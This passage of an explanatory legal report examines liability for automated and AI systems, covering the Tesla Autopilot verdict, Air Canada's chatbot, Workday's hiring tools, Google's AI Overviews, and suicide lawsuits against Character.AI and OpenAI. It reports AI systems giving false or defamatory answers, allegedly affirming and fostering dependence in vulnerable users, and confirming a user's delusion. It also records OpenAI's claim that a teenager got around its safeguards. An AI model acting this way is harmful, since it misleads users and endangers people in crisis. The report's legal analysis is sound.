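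The warning claim was harder to make because Florida law usually does not accept that a warning's wording hurt someone who never read it. But the manual was an electronic document on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to find there. Bloom therefore let the jury consider whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read them. The messages on the display did not protect Tesla either. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so in law they were closer to instructions than to warnings.

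The jury also heard about Tesla's marketing. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make the cars less safe. No evidence showed that McGee had heard this, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Even at that rate, the misunderstanding would be dangerous across two million cars.

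Bloom dismissed two other claims. One alleged a manufacturing defect, but nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The other, for negligent misrepresentation, failed because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said. People hurt by someone else's misplaced trust in a product may therefore have to sue over its design or warnings, even if the maker's advertising created that trust.

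### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was a third party. That probably weakened Tesla's argument that victims had accepted the risk.

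Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages.

| Damages | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.57 million** |

McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, and hardly any driver could pay that much. Without punitive damages, the victims would have received $42.57 million from Tesla and whatever McGee had agreed to pay, for losses the jury put at $129 million.

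Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and the jury set the $200 million without a formula. The plaintiffs had to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its conduct was and how much money it had, but not to award an amount that would ruin the company.

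The handling of the crash data may also have influenced the jurors. Cummings told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought they had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Bloom had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punishment, and Tesla attached the podcast transcript to its motion. Cummings was not on the jury, so her remark is weak evidence of its reasons, but it makes the punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault.

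### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can file it again.

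Much of the money depends on how the court reads a Florida statute that generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded". If "awarded" refers to the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award falls within it. Tesla argues that it refers only to the $42.57 million Tesla owes. Tesla also argues that the Constitution caps them at that same amount, and that its conduct did not justify punitive damages at all.

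| If the appeals court | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| Upholds the judgment | $242.57 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| Rules for Tesla on liability | Nothing |

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, less than it would pay in any of the first three cases.

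Tesla's reading of the cap has some logic. Tesla points out that a company 1 per cent at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could otherwise face $900,000 in punitive damages. However, under this reading, the more a jury blames the driver, the less it can punish the maker, even if the maker's misconduct was encouraging the driver's mistake.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the main policy argument for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It argues that a carmaker that adds one safety feature should not have to pay for leaving out three more, because it might then decide to add none. The missing features could also cause crashes, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind.

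That is a good objection to requiring more automatic braking in 2019. It is a weaker objection to requiring the other two features, a restriction on where Autopilot works and a camera that watches the driver. General Motors had sold a rival system with both since 2017. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made it less useful to people like McGee, but Tesla already told them in the manual not to use it on other roads.

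### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, it protects the technology and its maker at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over with unreliable readings. They received much of the blame for the crash.

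McGee does not fit the description well, because he controlled his speed, could have looked up, and had ignored many warnings over three months. The parties agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. A jury could reasonably assign him most of the fault without making him a scapegoat.

Elish's idea fits Tesla's defence much better than it fits the verdict. After losing, Tesla maintained that McGee was "solely at fault", according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. To accept that, the jury would have had to look only at the final seconds before the crash. Over the previous three months, Tesla knew that he was misusing Autopilot and could have stopped him from using it. The jury gave weight to both periods. It assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but the judgment makes Tesla pay nearly three quarters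 of the combined $329 million in damages.

The result is only partly reassuring. It took the plaintiffs six years, depended on recovered data and a punitive award, and may be overturned on appeal. If it is, Tesla will pay for at most a third of the harm from a crash that its own software update might have prevented.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will settle in advance part of the question of who is responsible. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted if, for example, the car runs a red light while driving itself, and the regulator deals with the company instead.

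The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it properly requests this and leaves enough time to respond. An injured person does not need to work out who was at fault, because an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

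None of this would have changed McGee's position as an ordinary driver, because Autopilot required constant supervision and so would not have qualified as self-driving. The Act distinguishes sharply between cars that drive themselves and cars that help a driver. A company can therefore limit its responsibilities by selling a system that falls just short of self-driving but feels self-driving to its customers. Parliament anticipated some of this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

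The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private motorist can yet rely on the immunity.

### Carmakers that promised to pay

Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability without a statute requiring it. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo has not yet sold the public a car to which this promise would apply.

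From 2022 Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot, which let drivers in Germany, and later in California and Nevada, take their eyes off the road in some conditions. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility if the system malfunctioned while the customer was using it properly, so a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable. The promise may have added little to what product liability law already required, but it made it harder for Mercedes to blame a customer for looking away.

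Mercedes restricted Drive Pilot much more tightly than Tesla restricted Autopilot. At its American launch, Drive Pilot worked only on certain mapped highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Regulators required some of these limits, but a company that expects to pay for crashes also has a reason to stop its system from working where it is likely to cause them. The restrictions made Drive Pilot less attractive to buyers. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class introduced in January 2026, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to build.

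## Air Canada and Workday: suing the deployer and suing the vendor

Tesla built Autopilot and sold it directly to drivers, so the crash victims knew which company to sue. The choice is harder when one company supplies an AI system and another uses it. In Canada, a passenger sued Air Canada as the deployer of a chatbot and won $812.02. In California, a job applicant is suing Workday, a vendor of finished hiring software, after its customers rejected the applicant more than a hundred times. Neither claimant sued both the vendor and the deployer, so neither case has divided the cost between them.

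### The chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its reply linked to a page on the same website explaining that Air Canada did not accept claims after travel.

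Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for two one-way tickets and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt that duty because it was selling a service to a consumer.

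Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The airline also said the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. A clear notice beside the chatbot might have made it less reasonable to rely on the answer, but the decision mentions no such notice.

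Air Canada's contractual defence failed because the airline relied on terms in its tariff, the conditions that govern its tickets, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline.

Rivers awarded $650.88, roughly the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted fares, plus interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The decision does not bind any court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow lawyers that it was "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that followed pre-programmed rules. The tribunal's conclusion is hardly radical, since businesses have long been responsible for what they tell their customers.

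### What Air Canada could have recovered from a supplier

Air Canada was the only respondent, and it gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. If it had rented the model from a developer on standard terms like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have had no indemnity for a wrong answer and almost no promise about accuracy that it could sue on. The usual cap on recovery, which is based on annual fees, would probably not matter for a single passenger, since a large airline is likely to pay far more in fees each year than the $812 it owed here. The cap could matter if thousands of passengers had received the same answer.

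The airline might also have asked a court to make the developer contribute as a fellow wrongdoer. It would generally have had to show that the developer was itself liable to Moffatt, so the source of the false answer would have mattered. If the airline had loaded an outdated policy into the chatbot, the developer could hardly have been to blame. If the model had invented the 90-day rule despite being given the correct page, the airline would have had a better case. The developer could still have replied that it had warned customers about errors and left them to check the answers.

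Even then, the airline may not have lost much. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Without the false answer, Air Canada would have sold the tickets at the discounted price or not at all. After paying the refund, it still had the price of two discounted tickets. A developer could argue that the airline only gave back money it had gained from the mistake, and that it lost only the fees, the interest and some staff time.

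Leaving this loss with Air Canada seems fair because the airline knew its own refund policy and, according to its employee, could update the chatbot. The clinic whose chatbot lost its warfarin warning after a developer's update would have a stronger claim to have the developer share the cost, but it would face the same contractual obstacles.

### More than a hundred failed applications

Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and he alleges that every application failed. One job, at Hewlett Packard, closely resembled the work he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour.

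Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His main surviving theory is disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. A claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate. Mobley would find it hard to show such a pattern by suing the employers one at a time, because he would have to prove it separately for each company, using only that company's applicants.

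Workday answered that the federal discrimination statutes regulate employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for its customers. However, the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it, and choosing which applicants to reject is one of those functions.

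Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she ruled on whether he had a legal claim, not on whether the software was biased. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

### Why agency law reached the vendor

Mobley was not a party to the agreement between Workday and an employer, so contract law would not ordinarily let him enforce any promise in it about fair screening. But the agreement could not cancel his statutory rights. Even if it made the employer alone responsible for hiring, the employer's agent would still be liable to him under the statute.

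Agency law usually makes a company liable for what its agent did, but Lin read the discrimination statutes as making the agent liable too. Workday objected that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, had refused in 1993 to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin replied that the appeals court had thought individual liability unnecessary because employers control their supervisors closely and would stop them from discriminating. Nothing in the complaint suggested that employers had that much control over Workday's algorithms.

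The customers' weak control thus became a reason to hold the vendor liable. The outcome of disputes over drivers depends on the hiring company's control over the worker. Here Workday was in the position of the hired worker, but it had the control its customers lacked.

To test Workday's argument, Lin described a vendor that designs its tool, without the employers' knowledge, to reject everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. Lin also discussed an older case about a pension administrator that used tables giving women lower benefits. If selling software were a defence, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system to do the same calculation.

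The ruling does not cover every software vendor. Lin emphasised that Workday's tools allegedly recommended and rejected candidates rather than just applying the employer's criteria by rote. If a hospital tells a program to remove applicants without a nursing licence, the program's vendor has probably not taken over the hiring decision. It is also unclear whether agency extends to companies further up the supply chain. If an employer wrote its own prompt and used a general-purpose model to sort CVs, the model's developer would have a better argument than Workday that the employer had delegated nothing to it.

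### Workday's reply that employers are in control

Workday has argued throughout that its customers make the decisions. In 2024, according to the National Law Review, it denied performing any function that employers traditionally perform. It later opposed a collective action, in which other applicants can choose to join the case, by arguing that it had no uniform policy to challenge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Workday pointed out that employers decide whether to use its AI features and that a feature could have different effects at different companies.

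In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification for the age claims, which allows the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. Four more people over 40 had joined Mobley, and all said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. Lin noted that the proposed group was already limited to people whose applications employers had evaluated with the AI features. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can try to show that the applicants' situations are too different to be handled as a group.

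The group could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The number of possible victims is smaller, because many people applied more than once and many applications would have failed anyway.

Workday's point about control will matter more when the court considers who was harmed. If a recruiter read every application and ignored the software's score, a biased score harmed no one. If the software ranked 500 applicants and the recruiter read only the top 30, the applicant ranked 400th had no chance of being hired, even though the employer formally made the decision. Records of how recruiters used the scores could show which of these happened.

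The more recent rulings have mostly gone against Workday:

- **March 2026:** Lin held that job applicants, and not just existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little in practice.
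- **June 2026:** Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim.
- **July 2026:** Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age discrimination question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability as an agent to depend on its customers' liability. In the June ruling, Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. This holding helps applicants, who might otherwise have had to prove a case against each employer before they could recover anything from Workday.

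If Workday loses, it may want its customers to share the cost. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that the main federal employment discrimination statute gives an employer no right to contribution from others who took part in the discrimination. A vendor treated as an employer could also lack that right. It would then depend on the indemnities in its contracts, which some courts might refuse to enforce.

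### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

Google both develops and deploys the AI Overviews that appear above its search results, so it has no other company in the chain to blame. In January 2026 its search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unexpected bills and frequent changes of name. Google's system had apparently mixed up the publisher with other businesses. One of the overview's linked sources, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

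The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. A search eight days later still produced similar text. The summary had changed by the hearing, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company.

On 28 May the Munich court, LG München I (2026), issued an injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. German courts generally hold search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question in new words and made claims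 that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the text with its sources.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link.

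Like Lin, they worried that nobody would be responsible. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites over claims that had never appeared on those sites. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company might have no remedy for a falsehood that took some work to expose.

The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management. The publishers won an injunction, which did not require them to prove fault, rather than damages. Four days later a Berlin court rejected a claim that overviews recommending cheap imitations of branded perfumes infringed the brand's trademarks. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. The legal test also differed, because trademark infringement depends on whether Google used the brand in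 its own commercial communication.

### What companies would do differently

A deployer's simplest response to *Moffatt* is to make its chatbot quote the official policy instead of paraphrasing it. But small awards give companies little reason to spend money on checking a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers a year, each of whom loses $650, and the airline could prevent this for $50,000. The passengers lose $650,000 in total. If only 20 bring a claim and each wins about $800, the airline pays $16,000, which is less than the $50,000 it would spend on prevention. Bad publicity may change that calculation. The chatbot's supplier has even less reason to act unless the airline demands better terms.

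A collective action can make prevention worthwhile by combining many small claims. It also puts pressure on the vendor, which has the best evidence of bias. An employer that interviews four of 20 applicants over 40 and six of 20 younger ones cannot tell whether the gap comes from biased software or chance, but a vendor that sees the same rates across a million applications can. After *Mobley*, Workday has a reason to compare those rates and correct the tool. Employers, who can also be liable for discrimination in their own hiring, have a reason to ask for the results before they turn the feature on.

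A vendor could instead try to look less like an agent by replacing "reject" with "low match" and requiring a recruiter to click a button. That would help applicants if recruiters then read the applications, but not if they approved hundreds of rejections at once. Courts can discourage superficial changes by looking at what recruiters did with the scores, much as they looked past the label on a driver's contract. A vendor might also avoid testing for bias so that plaintiffs have no damaging report to find. This is less attractive under disparate impact law, where ignorance of the bias is not a defence, than under a rule that requires intent.

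The Munich ruling gives Google a reason to compare each overview with its sources before publishing it, and to keep closer to their wording. A general disclaimer that AI makes mistakes would probably protect it less. The cheapest response may be to show no overview when someone asks whether a named company is a scam. That would spare honest businesses from false accusations, but people would lose some accurate warnings. The court required Google to substantiate the damaging factual claims and did not accept anonymous customer reviews as sufficient evidence, so even a true warning could be risky to publish.

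It is hard to predict how the Munich reasoning would apply to the clinic's chatbot. The judges held Google responsible because it offered the AI to the public and had sole influence over the algorithms. Here, the clinic offers the chatbot to the public, but the developer has most of the influence over the algorithms. The patient could sue the clinic on much the same basis as Moffatt sued Air Canada. She could not easily copy Mobley's claim against Workday, because ordinary negligence law has no equivalent of the clause that treats an employer's agent as an employer. To succeed against the developer, she would have to show that the developer itself owed her a duty of care or that its model was a defective product.

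## Character.AI, Google and OpenAI: chatbots treated as products

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her teenage son. She argued that its chatbot app was a defective product and that the company owed him a duty of care. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those against Google, which had supplied computing power and, Garcia said, much of the technology. The case settled before trial. In California, the parents of Adam Raine have made similar claims against OpenAI, which responds that their son broke its terms of use.

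### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which exchanged romantic messages with him. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024.

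These facts come from Garcia's complaint. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume they were true, as Judge Lin did in the Workday case. She decided only whether the law would allow a claim based on them.

Character Technologies, which makes the app, argued that it provided a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. For instance, an appeals court had declined to apply strict liability to the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, after someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

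Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms that the company had programmed into its characters, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She added that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so Garcia could sue over the design even if it was the conversations that ultimately hurt her son.

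The negligence claim also survived. Garcia argued that Character Technologies owed Sewell a duty because it controlled the app. Conway found no authority for that, since a duty to prevent suicide usually comes from custody of a person, as when a hospital confines a patient. However, Florida law also places a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. On the facts alleged, the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. The company's control over the app therefore still supported Garcia's claim, because it let the company control the risk.

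### Google's alleged role

Google did not release Character.AI, so Garcia had to show another connection between Google and the app. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders left that November to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

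Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had made a component of the app. A component supplier can be liable if its part is defective, or if it plays a substantial role in building the part into a product and this makes the product defective. Conway allowed the claim to continue because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public.

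The lawyers also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, meaning that it knowingly gave substantial help to a wrongdoer. Carelessly overlooking a danger does not count as knowledge. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google actually knew the app was defective. On substantial help, she had to consider a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding Islamic State, which had used the same service as everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google's cloud services were different because Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

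Both theories would have been hard to prove at trial. Google could have known that LaMDA might mislead people without knowing that another company's app was harming children. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google replied that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure. The ruling is narrower than that suggests, because it relied on allegations of a shared history and tailored services. A cloud company that rents standard servers to any customer would have a much better defence.

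Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury heard the case, and settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not available at the time, so outsiders could not tell how the defendants had split the cost. The court never found either company liable. Other claimants can cite Conway's reasoning, but other judges can reject it.

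### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They described his death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages.

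A motion filed by lawyers in related cases describes the design choices in more detail. The lawyers say that ChatGPT remembered intimate facts about its users, imitated human empathy, affirmed users' feelings and encouraged them to keep talking at any hour. They also say that this was designed to make people psychologically dependent, and that it succeeded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the motion, warns that the motion is partisan.

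Most of these features also have ordinary uses. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and someone who cannot sleep may welcome a patient reply. Much will therefore depend on whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer without losing those benefits, for instance by having it stop affirming everything a user feels once the user mentions suicide.

### Testing the terms-of-use defence

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" of the product, including "unforeseeable use", and cited a term telling users not to rely on its output, TechSpot reported. PC Gamer quoted another passage stating that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said Adam had got around its safeguards, which its terms forbid. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame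 onto a teenager for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*.

The terms are a weak contractual defence against a 16-year-old's family, because people in California can usually cancel contracts they made as minors. In Florida, Garcia disowned any contract that her son had made. But that would not help most of the other families, because three of the five people whose deaths feature in the cases covered by the motion were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

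OpenAI can also use the terms as evidence that the user was at fault. If a jury agreed, this would normally reduce the damages without eliminating them. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 30 per cent of the fault on the user, OpenAI would owe $7 million. To defeat a product liability claim completely in California, a company generally has to show that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable.

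OpenAI could hardly persuade a jury that it never imagined a suicidal user, because its own usage policy mentions suicide, and a company that expressly forbids a use has thought of it. OpenAI may have called the use "unforeseeable" because a defendant's first answer usually lists every possible defence so as not to lose any.

A company with no policy would not look much more innocent, though a developer might object that using a policy as evidence punishes companies for writing rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and anyone could foresee that some of them would be suicidal. A court can therefore reach the same conclusion about foresight without the policy.

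Knowing about a danger matters more if a company can do something about it. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, and if the complaint is accurate, its software had repeatedly flagged the danger in Adam's messages. Tesla was in a similar position when its cars recorded George McGee repeatedly misusing Autopilot and still let him use the system. However, an automatic flag does not prove that any employee read the messages. The right response is also less obvious than locking a driver out of Autopilot. Ending the conversation might have left Adam more alone. Alerting a parent would be easier to justify for a 16-year-old than for an adult, but it might also stop some teenagers from confiding in anyone.

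OpenAI's best evidence is probably its claim, reported in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system could detect the risk, which makes any harmful replies in the same conversations harder to excuse.

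The argument about getting around safeguards also deserves some weight, since a developer cannot stop everyone who carefully disguises a request. But a safeguard that a distressed 16-year-old can defeat may be a poor one. Forbidding people to get around it does little to protect them, because a person in a suicidal crisis is among the least likely to obey the terms of use. For similar reasons, courts have sometimes refused to let a psychiatric hospital blame a suicidal patient for the act the hospital was supposed to prevent. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI did not have custody of Adam, and Conway declined to extend the hospital rule to an app.

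Some victims never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a court has allowed one lawsuit over the deaths to continue. OpenAI cannot say that Adams broke its terms, but it can argue that Soelberg's crime was the real cause. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has taken a similar position over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

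Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for another person's misuse only if it was unforeseeable, but that they apply this test flexibly. Some have protected gun makers even where misuse was foreseeable. In these cases, OpenAI's knowledge of what a particular user was saying could therefore matter more than its rules.

### Where the California cases stand

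In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the move, while Adam's father and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a single trial judge took charge of them. Grouping them avoids 12 separate disputes over the same internal documents, but the Raines, who sued first, have to proceed alongside families who sued months later.

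Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the existing group of cases. The February order decided only how the courts would manage the cases, not whether ChatGPT was defective or whether the terms-of-use defence was sound.

### The lawsuits by state attorneys general

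State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits that share long passages. Texas followed on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

In the eight October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people, especially parents, into thinking ChatGPT was safe. Bernard and Hendrix list the alleged harms, which include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states say OpenAI misled people partly through an age rating of 12 or 13 and over and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.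 Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

OpenAI responded that its protections for different age groups lead the industry, and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies.

The terms of use do little to help OpenAI against the main claim, because if a company misled parents about a product's safety, it did so before any child broke a rule. The states can also rely on many incidents at once and may not have to prove what caused any one death, which is likely to be the hardest part of a family's case. But they must show that particular statements were misleading, and OpenAI can argue that a word like "safe" is too vague to be false. Any penalties would usually go to the state, not the families.

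The October suits, along with litigation in Florida and Texas, put similar claims before courts in ten states. If those courts reach different results, OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT everywhere to satisfy the strictest one, since running a different version in each state would be awkward.

### Product, service or speech?

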